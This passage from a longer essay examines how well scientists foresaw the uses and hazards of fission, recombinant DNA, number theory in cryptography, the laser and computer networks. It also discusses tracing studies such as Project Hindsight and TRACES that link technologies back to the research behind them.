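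Wellerstein replied that this was picking the correct parts out of many wrong ones. Szilard had named uranium for the wrong reason and had not shown that his reactions would run fast enough for a bomb. Gene's point about the masses matters because it means Szilard was reasoning properly from bad data. But it doesn't make the patent a forecast that others should have believed, since no one had better data. Szilard foresaw the use and the general form of the mechanism, but he could not identify a reaction that worked, and the patent predicts no date.

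Katja Grace examined Szilard's record in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wanted to know whether anyone had predicted a dangerous technology years ahead and done something useful about it. According to MIRI's *New report*, she credited him with several successful predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She also found that his patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military.

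The patent may have benefited Szilard most. By December 1938 he had given up on the elements he thought most promising, and he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later he heard about fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into large pieces, and cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

### The reaction to fission in 1939

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 by firing neutrons at it, but thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, which is only a little over half as heavy as uranium, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. When Frisch told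 Niels Bohr, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

Once physicists knew about fission, its uses were obvious to many of them. On 25 January 1939, John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his laboratory notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" In California, Robert Oppenheimer at first offered a proof that fission was impossible. Within hours he had seen the measurements, suggested that the split should release neutrons, and begun talking about power and bombs. By Ord's account, three physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week, whereas only two people are known to have thought of it in the previous six years.

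Physicists and the press openly discussed the possibility of a nuclear explosion in 1939. An American science magazine mentioned explosives on 11 February. In April, Bohr told a meeting of physicists that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory, and newspapers reported his remark. In *Nuclear Physics*, a note published in *Nature* in May, Adler and von Halban (1939) warned that a system with a high concentration of uranium might explode.

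Szilard tried to persuade physicists to hold back their results. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", though he later agreed to a delay. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and published a count of the neutrons released per fission. Grace concluded, according to MIRI, that his paper led several countries to start weapons programmes.

Yet most physicists thought a bomb was remote. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it looked hopeless. Bohr said in April that building a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Britain's chief scientific adviser did not believe anyone could make one. Many researchers assumed that if a bomb was possible at all, the next generation would build it.

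Even Szilard misjudged the engineering. In August 1939 he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt. It said that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but that such bombs "might very well prove to be too heavy for transportation by air". Six years later aircraft dropped two of them. The letter was right about the bomb's use, mechanism and destructive power, but it was wrong about the weight and did not predict when a bomb would be built.

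Numerical estimates from the next few years show how much uncertainty remained after the mechanism was known. The first three come from Ord. The last two are from Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, as Wellerstein described them to Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014).

| Estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Francis Perrin, May 1939: uranium needed | 44 tons, or 13 with a layer reflecting neutrons back | 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb |
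| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940: uranium-235 needed | About 1 kg | About 50 kg in the Hiroshima bomb |
| British committee, July 1941: cost of a separation plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Bush, late 1942: cost of the project | $400 million | $2 billion |
| Bush, late 1942: start of bomb production | End of 1944 or start of 1945 | July 1945 |

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb was too low by a factor of about 50, although the Hiroshima bomb contained more than twice what it needed. Their memorandum still persuaded the British government to investigate, because it correctly implied that a bomb would be small enough to build and carry. Bush's predicted date was only about half a year off, but Wellerstein calls this something of a coincidence, because the project did not go as Bush had planned.

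Social effects also became easier to predict. During the war Bush, Bohr and Szilard all expected that if one country built a bomb, others would respond by building their own, and they proposed or supported ways to prevent an arms race. Wellerstein, who criticizes Szilard's patent, told Grace that they were truly visionary about this. Peaceful uses were harder to judge. In January 1939 Szilard told the banker Lewis Strauss that nuclear power would probably not be cost-effective. In the 1950s Strauss, by then head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter".

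### Why the use was easier to foresee than the mechanism

Badash and colleagues explain the surprise of 1939 by pointing out that people had long imagined using atomic energy but had not foreseen fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits in two. Every reaction physicists had seen removed only a small piece from a nucleus, except for a few in which very light nuclei broke up. The optimists hoped to make these known processes more efficient, and the sceptics showed that this would not work.

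It is harder to say whether fission was foreseeable. It probably was as one possibility among many, but not as something to plan around. Noddack had suggested it, and physicists already had the measurements needed to calculate that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. But some of the best chemists and physicists in the world spent four years misreading the evidence. Bohr's remark suggests that they should have known, but that may be hindsight bias.

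Knowing how atomic energy might be used, but not how it could be released, was little help to anyone deciding which research to support or restrict. Soddy's warning would have read much the same in any year from 1903 to 1938, and it would not have directed a government in 1934 to Fermi's laboratory, where researchers were trying to make new elements. In 1936 Rutherford doubted that even the most imaginative scientist could usually foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery. He proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to watch for harmful applications as they emerged, which seems a reasonable response to this uncertainty. The committee would have had to work quickly, because public discussion of bombs began within weeks of the discovery of fission.

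The case does not generalise very far. Atomic energy was unusual in that physicists could measure it decades before they could release it at will, and a large store of energy has two obvious uses, power and explosives. A new method in mathematics or biology usually has no comparable measure of its potential. There is also selection bias, since the people who imagined the bomb also imagined radium-powered cars and a chain of explosions that would consume the planet, which few histories dwell on.

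Ord warns against relying too much on this one example and suggests comparing it with others, such as radar and the sequencing of the human genome. He still concludes that confident dismissals by prominent experts are weaker evidence than they seem. That lesson is fair but incomplete, because Rutherford's dismissal was correct about the method he described. It is more useful to ask whether an expert's objection covers every possible mechanism or only the known ones.

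## Case histories: recombinant DNA, number theory, the laser and computer networks

Physicists speculated about atomic energy for nearly forty years before they found fission. Biologists had much less time with recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. They began arguing about its dangers in 1971 and had a practical method by 1973. By 1975, before the technique had led to a single product, they had recorded their fears and hopes, which makes what they foresaw unusually easy to check. The records for number theory, the laser and computer networks are thinner, but they include statements by leading experts of the time.

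### How gene splicing works

DNA is the long molecule that carries an organism's genes. It usually has two strands, written in four chemical "letters" that pair up across the strands. Unrelated species rarely exchange it. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and two colleagues reported a simple way to splice pieces of DNA together and copy them in bacteria. Cohen, in *The Manipulation of Genes*, a magazine article from 1975, explains the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

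1. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever it meets a certain sequence of six letters. By chance this happens about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, so each piece is long enough to hold a few genes. The cuts are staggered, which leaves four unpaired letters at each end.
2. All these ends match, so a piece of toad DNA will stick to a piece of bacterial DNA. A second enzyme seals the joint.
3. Researchers use this to splice the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.
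4. A calcium salt lets the rings pass into bacteria. Only about one bacterium in a million takes one up, but the ring also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. The antibiotic kills the other bacteria, and the survivors multiply, copying the foreign gene as they do.

Cohen (2013) recalls in *DNA cloning* that he was studying how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, while Boyer was studying the enzymes bacteria use to destroy foreign DNA. Neither had set out to invent genetic engineering. They planned the experiment in Hawaii in November 1972. A senior colleague at Stanford thought such a "messy" design would probably produce nothing anyone could interpret, but the experiment had worked by March 1973.

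### The hazards biologists named

The first alarm about recombinant DNA came before the method existed. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) recounts that in June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a laboratory course, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that this might give people cancer. He and a colleague drafted a warning to two journals but never sent it, and Berg dropped the plan anyway. According to Cohen, the experiment might well have failed, because researchers later found that inserting DNA where Berg's group did broke a gene that the carrier DNA needed to copy itself.

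Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, and one listener remarked that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to". The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

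- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" warned that a dangerous gene might spread widely, because *E. coli* lives in people and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The paper acknowledged that this concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Scientists around the world nevertheless observed the pause it proposed.

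In February 1975, 139 scientists from 17 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of precaution, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, including any with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

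The organisers wrote that nobody could foresee all the experiments people might do, and that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. They therefore wanted scientists to review the risks regularly.

The meeting left out some subjects on purpose. Berg and Singer, who helped organise it, explain in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that they omitted the ethics of genetically engineering plants, animals and people, partly because they lacked time and partly because such uses seemed speculative and distant. The conference also excluded biological weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released*, although the subject evidently came up in conversation. People had nonetheless thought about these matters. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history magazine *Distillations*, reports that Janet Mertz,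 the student who was to do Berg's SV40 experiment, worried in 1971 that success could be a step towards eugenics. Historians who relied only on the official statement would underestimate what biologists had foreseen.

### What happened to the hazards

By 1995 biologists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from them. They also reported that genes move between species in nature, which weakened the fear that the technique would break down a barrier evolution depended on.

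Direct tests had supported the same conclusion much earlier. In 1975 British researchers had volunteers swallow the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and found that it survived only briefly in the gut. In 1979 American government scientists reported testing the cancer-virus scenario by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and feeding the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, had already begun to loosen its rules in 1978 and made them voluntary in 1981.

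An accident-free record is more reassuring when it covers more comparable experiments. If N experiments produce no accident, the true accident rate is probably below about 3/N, since a higher rate would have produced at least one accident more than 95% of the time. For a million routine experiments, that limit is 3 in a million. But if researchers have done only 1,000 experiments of a more dangerous type, the limit is 3 in 1,000, which would be alarming if an accident could start an epidemic. The early years of the record are also less informative because containment was strict then.

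The evidence of safety is strong for ordinary gene splicing but weak for the experiments that worried people most. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. No people were harmed, but the result supported the general worry raised in 1974 that a transferred gene could make a microbe more dangerous in unexpected ways.

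### Whether the precautions were prudent

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so. He complained at Asilomar that nobody could measure the risks, and in 1977 he wrote that the affair was "hopelessly overblown". The damage he had in mind was partly political. According to Cohen, the public inferred that the dangers must be horrific if the researchers themselves were worried. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg told a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

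He later grew proud of it, and David Baltimore, another signatory, says things would have been much worse without it. Berg and Singer argue that speaking up early helped scientists avoid restrictive national laws and get guidelines that officials could relax as evidence came in.

Others doubt that scientists deserve so much of the credit. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, point to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a review board of local residents held public meetings twice a week in the autumn of 1976. The city then adopted stricter rules than the NIH's, including laboratory inspections, and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT might have attracted that industry anyway, but the rules did not drive it away. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that letting scientists govern themselves has bred distrust in the long run. That is hard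 to test, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted if the scientists had kept quiet.

The pause itself seems reasonable. It delayed some experiments by about seven months, which was worth accepting even if the chance of an epidemic was only one in several thousand. The fact that no epidemic followed doesn't show the pause was a mistake, because that was always the likely outcome. Watson's side has a better case against the years of strict rules that came afterwards. Some critics argued in 1975, from their knowledge of microbes, that the new bacteria posed no risk at all. The Asilomar organisers admitted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that they would need help from people who did. Specialists in infection may therefore have been better able to foresee the low risk than the molecular biologists who raised the alarm.

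### Drugs, an industry and edited genes

Biologists did better at predicting the main benefits. Cohen wrote in 1975 that bacteria might cheaply make hormones and antibiotics, and that the method would "perhaps" provide a basis for putting new genes into plants and animals. Patients began receiving human insulin made by bacteria in 1982, and farmers were planting engineered crops by the mid-1990s. He also suggested that bacteria might make enzymes that turn sunlight directly into food or usable energy, but this has not become a significant source of food or energy. Encyclopedia.com's *Cohen, Stanley N. (1935- )* mentions another early hope, that microbes able to take nitrogen from the air would reduce the need for fertiliser in maize and wheat fields, but most growers of both crops still depend on it half a century later.

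Scientists tended to be wrong about when applications would arrive. Berg and Singer recall that people at the time of Asilomar expected important products soon, but genes proved harder to manipulate than they had thought.

Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin proposed gene therapy, the treatment of disease by changing a patient's genes, in *Science* in 1972, before a method for it existed. They warned that nobody knew enough to try it safely. Roblin later helped to organise the Asilomar conference. Doctors began the first approved trial for an inherited disease in 1990, and American regulators first licensed such a treatment in 2017.

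People also foresaw that someone might alter human heredity. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, warned on television in 1977 that recombinant DNA could lead to the "genetic engineering of people". In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins from embryos whose genes he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at almost any chosen sequence. Signer could not have predicted this method, because biologists did not notice the repeated DNA sequences behind CRISPR until 1987 and needed another 25 years to turn them into a tool.

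The Asilomar organisers treated industry mainly as a possible source of larger accidents and did not discuss who would own the technique. When a Stanford official who had read about the work in a newspaper suggested a patent, Cohen's first reaction was "quite negative". The universities eventually licensed the technique 461 times. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled in value when they began trading in 1980. By 1995 Berg and Singer were reporting worries that business was blurring the role of universities. They were also surprised that recombinant DNA had affected forensics, and thought very few people at Asilomar had foreseen how far its effects would reach. Their memories may be unreliable, but the 1975 statement supports them, since it devotes only one sentence to practical benefits.

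### Hardy and the uselessness of number theory

Number theory is the study of whole numbers, especially primes, which are numbers greater than 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and themselves. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy, a leading number theorist who hated war, wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it was "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". He thought that useful mathematics was mostly dull and elementary, and that beautiful mathematics had little effect on the world.

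Hardy was unlucky to cite relativity as a theory with no military use, because Frisch and Peierls had written their secret memorandum on a uranium bomb a few months earlier. Relativity explains where such a bomb's energy comes from, though it was of limited help in building one.

Number theory took longer. A traditional cipher has one key, which the sender and receiver must agree on secretly in advance. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to avoid this by publishing one key and keeping another secret. GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method independently in 1977, and it carries their initials, RSA. With very small primes it works like this:

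1. The receiver picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. The receiver works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then picks two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 20. The numbers 3 and 7 will do, because 3 × 7 = 21.
3. The receiver publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret.
4. To send the number 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31.
5. The receiver calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

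This works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. The remainders from dividing successive powers of a number by 33 repeat every 20 steps. Raising 4 to the power of 3, and the result to the power of 7, gives the 21st power of 4, which comes 20 steps after 4 itself and so leaves the same remainder. An eavesdropper who wants the secret 7 needs to know the 20, and so has to split 33 into 3 and 11. This is quick for 33, but if the two primes had 300 digits each, ordinary computers would take far too long by any published method.

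The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1874 that multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. He challenged his readers to find the two numbers whose product is 8,616,460,799 (they are 89,681 and 96,079), and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know them. The mathematics was therefore available long before Hardy wrote. But without electronic computers RSA would have been hopelessly slow, and few people needed to exchange secrets with strangers at a distance. A competent mathematician in 1940 could have foreseen that number theory might be useful in ciphers, since Lester Hill had published one in 1929 that used arithmetic with remainders, but public keys would have been much harder to foresee.

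Hardy was less wrong than popular accounts often suggest, because his forecast, like Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, included a qualifier. His "many years" turned out to be 33, which is respectable for a forecast made in wartime. He did worse in predicting that no discovery of his would ever make a difference to the world, for good or ill. In 1908 he had written a short letter on how the proportions of genes in a population stay stable, and geneticists still use the result.

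The inventors of RSA found its uses much easier to foresee. They opened their 1978 paper by suggesting that the era of electronic mail might soon arrive, and that people would want it to be private and signed. They were right about the need, but most people never learned to encrypt or sign their own email, and the method became important mainly for protecting connections to websites, such as those of shops and banks.

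### The laser

A laser works by putting many atoms into a high-energy state, then letting light of the right wavelength trigger them to release that energy as more light of the same wavelength, in step with the first. Charles Townes built a similar device for microwaves in 1954. In 1958 he and Arthur Schawlow published a paper on how to build one that used light. The paper dealt almost entirely with whether the device would work.

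Schawlow and Townes expected the laser to be useful for communications and for studying matter, though Schawlow later said they had no particular application in mind. They worked with Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, whose patent on their idea mentions communications in its title. According to Townes, its lawyers at first saw no point in applying for a patent, because light had never been important for communications.

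A simple calculation could have shown the laser's promise for communications. The wider the range of frequencies a signal can use, the more information it can carry. Visible light has a frequency of about 5 × 10¹⁴ hertz, and a telephone call needs a range of about 4,000 hertz. A range just a thousandth of light's frequency would therefore have room for 5 × 10¹¹ / 4,000, or about 125 million calls. Engineers still needed a way to carry the light, because fog and rain block a beam in the open air and the glass fibres of the time lost 99% of the light within about 20 metres. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham argued that impurities caused the loss and that purer glass could carry light about 50 times as far. The glassmaker Corning achieved this in 1970. Fibres now carry nearly all data between continents.

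Other early guesses about the laser varied in accuracy. Gordon Gould, a graduate student who independently worked out a design in 1957, listed measurement, radar and nuclear fusion among the possible uses. It took until 2022 for an American laboratory to get more energy out of a laser-driven fusion reaction than the light put in, and nobody yet generates electricity that way. When Theodore Maiman's employer, Hughes, announced the first working laser in July 1960, it suggested uses in science, industry, medicine and communications. A Los Angeles newspaper reported the discovery of a death ray. The US Navy put a laser that could disable small drones on a ship in 2014, but soldiers have found lasers far more useful for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

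Hughes's list was right in every category, but it would have been little help to an investor. It did not include shops using lasers to read price codes or people playing music with them. Both uses depended on cheap electronics that nobody had in 1960. Doctors in New York used a laser on a patient's eye as early as 1961, but the inventors had not foreseen the details of medical use. Townes liked to say that he had never heard of a detached retina when he was working on the idea.

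### Packet-switched networks

The internet depends on packet switching, in which the sending computer cuts a message into small blocks and labels each with its destination. The machines along the way pass each block on by whatever route is free, and the receiving computer puts the blocks back in order. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out a version in the early 1960s so that military communications could survive a nuclear attack. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, built the first large network of this kind, the ARPANET, so that researchers could share the expensive computers it was paying for at many universities.

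Lawrence Roberts, who led the ARPANET project, argued for it in 1967 as a way to share programs, data and computing power. He noted that people could also use it to send one another messages, but called this "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". The network carried its first message in 1969, and Ray Tomlinson sent the first email between two of its computers in 1971. By 1973, according to a study for ARPA, email made up about three quarters of the traffic. Roberts had foreseen six years earlier that people could send messages over the network, but had badly underestimated how much they would do so.

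J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who ran ARPA's computing programme, understood better that people would use computers to talk to each other. In 1963 he sent a memo to the "Intergalactic Computer Network", his joking name for the researchers he funded, asking how computers that used different languages could work together. In 1968 he and Robert Taylor predicted in *The Computer as a Communication Device* that "in a few years" people would communicate better through a machine than face to face, and that online communities would form around shared interests rather than places. They warned that a network open only to a favoured few would widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

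Much of this came true, though the general public took about 25 years to start going online. Like Roberts, Licklider and Taylor missed email. "You will not send a letter or a telegram," they wrote, because people would link their files to each other's instead. People now share documents this way, but they also send hundreds of billions of emails a day. Licklider and Taylor expected online life to be happier, which is debatable at best. They also predicted, not very seriously, that unemployment would disappear because everyone would be busy fixing the software.

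They said little about people who would use the network to cheat or pester others. The early users were researchers, mostly with ARPA contracts, who had good reasons to behave. But junk mail on paper was already familiar, and it would get worse on a network where messages were much cheaper to send. Suppose each sale earns an advertiser $10. If a letter costs 10 cents to post, one recipient in 100 has to buy something for the advertiser to break even. If an email costs a thousandth of a cent, one in a million is enough. Anyone who expected both low prices and open access could have predicted this in 1967. Jon Postel, one of the network's engineers, pointed out in 1975 that computers had no way to refuse unwanted messages. In 1978 a salesman sent the first well-known mass advertisement, to about 400 users. Thirty years later, security companies estimated that more than four fifths of email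 was junk.

Other kinds of abuse were foreseen earlier. Baran told a congressional committee in 1966 that linked computers would threaten privacy by making it easy to assemble scattered records about a person. He was thinking about how governments and companies would use the machines, while Roberts and Licklider were thinking mainly about researchers like themselves.

### What the cases have in common

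| Forecast | Use | Mechanism | Date | Scale | Social effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berg's committee, 1974: new genes in bacteria may spread disease | No documented case | Laboratory bacteria survived poorly in people | None given | None given | Did not predict the public alarm |
| Cohen, 1975: bacteria will make drugs | Right | Right | None given | None given | None given |
| Hardy, 1940: no warlike use of number theory for many years | Wrong eventually | None given | Held for 33 years | None given | None given |
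| Townes and Schawlow, 1958: light will carry communications | Right | Right about the laser, missed the fibre | None given | None given | None given |
| Roberts, 1967: researchers will share computers, and messages will matter little | Right about sharing | Right | Soon, correctly | Wrong about messages | None given |
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: people will communicate through computers | Right | Right about networks, missed email | Too early | Vague | Partly right |

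Once a method existed or was nearly ready, experts were fairly good at predicting its broad uses. They seldom gave dates or numbers, and most did not try to predict social effects. Several of the largest uses needed a second invention, such as clear glass fibre or cheap computers, which fits Rosenberg's argument about complementary inventions.

People also tended to foresee what their work had prepared them to see. According to Cohen, Berg's committee at first consisted mostly of experts on cancer viruses and concentrated on those viruses until other members joined. Researchers at a telephone company's laboratory thought of using the laser to carry telephone calls, and staff at an agency that paid for computers thought of using a network to share them. Hardy wanted mathematics to be harmless and concluded that it was. This suggests that people with different jobs would have foreseen different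 things, although four cases are too few to establish it.

All four cases are famous because the research turned out to matter, so we can't use them to estimate how often people foresee the consequences of research. A representative sample would include most of number theory, which still has no practical use, and research that raised unfounded fears. In 1969, for example, a physicist warned in *Nature* that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might be the most dangerous material on earth. The physicist feared that it could convert ordinary water into more of itself, but polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

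Roberts and Licklider worked on the same programme and published within about a year of each other. Historians will also conclude that the builders of the internet foresaw a great deal or very little depending on whether they quote only Licklider on online communities or only Roberts on messages.

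## Studies that trace technologies back to the research behind them

A historian who writes about one invention can choose which letters and articles to quote. Since the 1960s, government agencies and medical researchers have tried to replace such stories with counts. A tracing study usually goes through these steps:

1. Choose a technology that people use.
2. Find the pieces of research it needed, by interviewing experts or following citations.
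3. Date each piece and classify it by its purpose at the time, such as solving a weapon designer's problem or understanding how crystals form.
4. Count how much of the research had each purpose, and how long before the technology it took place.

If much of the essential research had no practical purpose, a funder who paid only for projects with a stated use would not have funded it. But the purpose of research is only indirect evidence of how foreseeable its uses were, because researchers can expect a use without aiming for it, and work with a precise aim may matter mainly for something else. Most tracing studies also have selection bias because they start from successes.

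### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department ran the first large tracing study in the 1960s to find out whether its spending on research had paid off. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 20 weapons and other equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a torpedo and a navigation satellite. Teams of military scientists and engineers compared most of them with the equipment they replaced and looked for new science or technology. The teams asked engineers where each idea had come from, interviewed the person named, and repeated this until they reached the originator.

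The teams counted "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They described 710, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that only 0.3% of the events, or about two, came from "undirected" science, meaning research that was not part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission.

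The teams worked backwards from finished weapons because pilot studies had shown that people who contribute knowledge, especially at the more basic stages, seldom know many of its eventual applications. This is the project's most direct evidence about foresight, although it is an impression from interviews and not a count. Over 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system, so even research with a definite goal tended to spread beyond it. For example, metallurgists developed a way to melt titanium and uranium in a vacuum, and steelmakers then adopted it almost unchanged.

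Engineers also had trouble predicting what research a planned weapon would need, even though they had specified the weapon themselves and were looking only a few years ahead. *Project HINDSIGHT* reports that development of at least three systems began after someone had wrongly given an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed. For one of the three, the Lance missile, about 41% of the events took place after development had started. The engineers had extrapolated from past experience, and they needed new research wherever they had been too optimistic.

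Experts often disagreed about which research would be useful. The teams examined a sample of important scientific contributions and found that the originators' colleagues had known about the work but sharply disputed its merit. Each originator had left the group and found funding elsewhere. Someone had seen the value of the approach, but a committee of specialists might well have rejected it. The sample doesn't include people who did the same and turned out to be wrong.

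To check the method, two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One team listed almost 40% more events than the other, including about 90% of the other team's events. The counting was therefore fairly reliable, but the rules for what to count made it almost certain that basic science would look unimportant. The teams counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which every guided missile depends on, added nothing to the total. They also looked back only to about 1945, or 1935 for science. The final report acknowledges that the project can't support a valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research, and Sherwin and Isenson made the same reservation about periods of 50 years or more.

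### TRACES and how far back to look

Hindsight's result was awkward for the National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund undirected research. The foundation commissioned its own study from a Chicago research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five innovations back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). It concludes that all five originated in "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

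The investigators went back as far as the 1850s. They classed about 70% of the events they found as nonmission research, 20% as mission-oriented research and 10% as development. Nonmission events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of the nonmission events had happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A study that looked back only 20 years, as Hindsight roughly did, would have missed most of the nonmission research.

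The same figures give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement this explains. Take 100 TRACES events and keep only those from the last 20 years:

- Nonmission research falls from 70 events to 21.
- Mission-oriented research falls from 20 events to about 12.
- Development stays at 10, if all of it happened in that period.

The nonmission share drops from 70% to just under half, which is still far above the 9% that Hindsight classed as science and the 0.3% it classed as undirected. The choice of technologies probably explains much of the remaining difference, since Hindsight mostly studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon and TRACES studied new civilian inventions. The two studies also defined their categories differently. Hindsight counted a university physicist's work in a Pentagon-coordinated programme as directed research, but TRACES could have counted the same experiment as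 nonmission if the physicist was motivated mainly by curiosity.

Each agency reached the conclusion that suited it. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit a more objective one. The foundation did have an interest in the result, and it studied only five innovations. But the Defense Department also had an interest in finding that defence money had supported about 95% of the useful events, and it staffed the investigating teams largely from its own laboratories.

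Together, the two studies suggest that a researcher's purpose predicts impact better over ten years than over thirty. Someone predicting the next version of a missile could have learned a lot by asking defence researchers what problems they were working on. TRACES starts its history of ferrites with the work of crystal chemists, but they would not have mentioned computer memories if asked the same question in 1895.

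### Comroe and Dripps in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, disliked Hindsight's conclusions. They also disliked the usual reply, which was to cite a few striking examples of useful basic research, and argued that such examples were no basis for a national science policy (Comroe and Dripps 1974). In 1976 they published a larger count in *Science*. They had asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With consultants' help, they then picked 529 key articles that had made the advances possible.

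They judged that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented, meaning that the authors showed no interest in a medical problem at the time. They classed 62% as basic research, which they defined as research into how something works, whatever the reason for doing it. At least 21% of the articles must therefore have been basic research by people who had a medical problem in mind. The 41% is more relevant to foreseeability, though the other 59% of articles may have been aimed at a different disease from the one they helped to treat.

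Richard Smith, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called the study "unscientific" in 1987. One of his complaints was that the paper did not explain how its authors had combined the physicians' votes. Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010) accepts that the paper leaves out details but considers the flaws minor, and expects that other researchers could fill the gaps well enough to repeat the work.

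By then a British group had tried applying Comroe and Dripps's method to the intensive care of newborn babies. In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) concluded that the study, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then designed a different method, in which specialists chose five of the most important advances through a Delphi survey, a poll in several rounds in which people can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. The group searched publication databases for the research behind each advance. Going back about 17 years, they classed between 2% and 21% of it as basic.

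Grant and colleagues studied a different branch of medicine and selected papers differently, so their range is not a corrected version of the 62%. They also warned against reading too much into it. If medicine resembles the innovations in TRACES, 17 years is also too short to catch most research that had no practical purpose. The range does show that the percentage depends heavily on the method, so neither figure is a sound basis for a research budget.

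People have used both studies in arguments about animal experiments anyway. Speaking of Research defends such experiments. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010) opposes them in basic research, partly on the grounds that such research seldom leads to cures. Ray Greek had cited the British replication in a panel discussion between the two sides. The two sides disagree about how often basic research leads to a treatment, and neither study could measure that, because both started from treatments that already existed.

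### Following promising research forward

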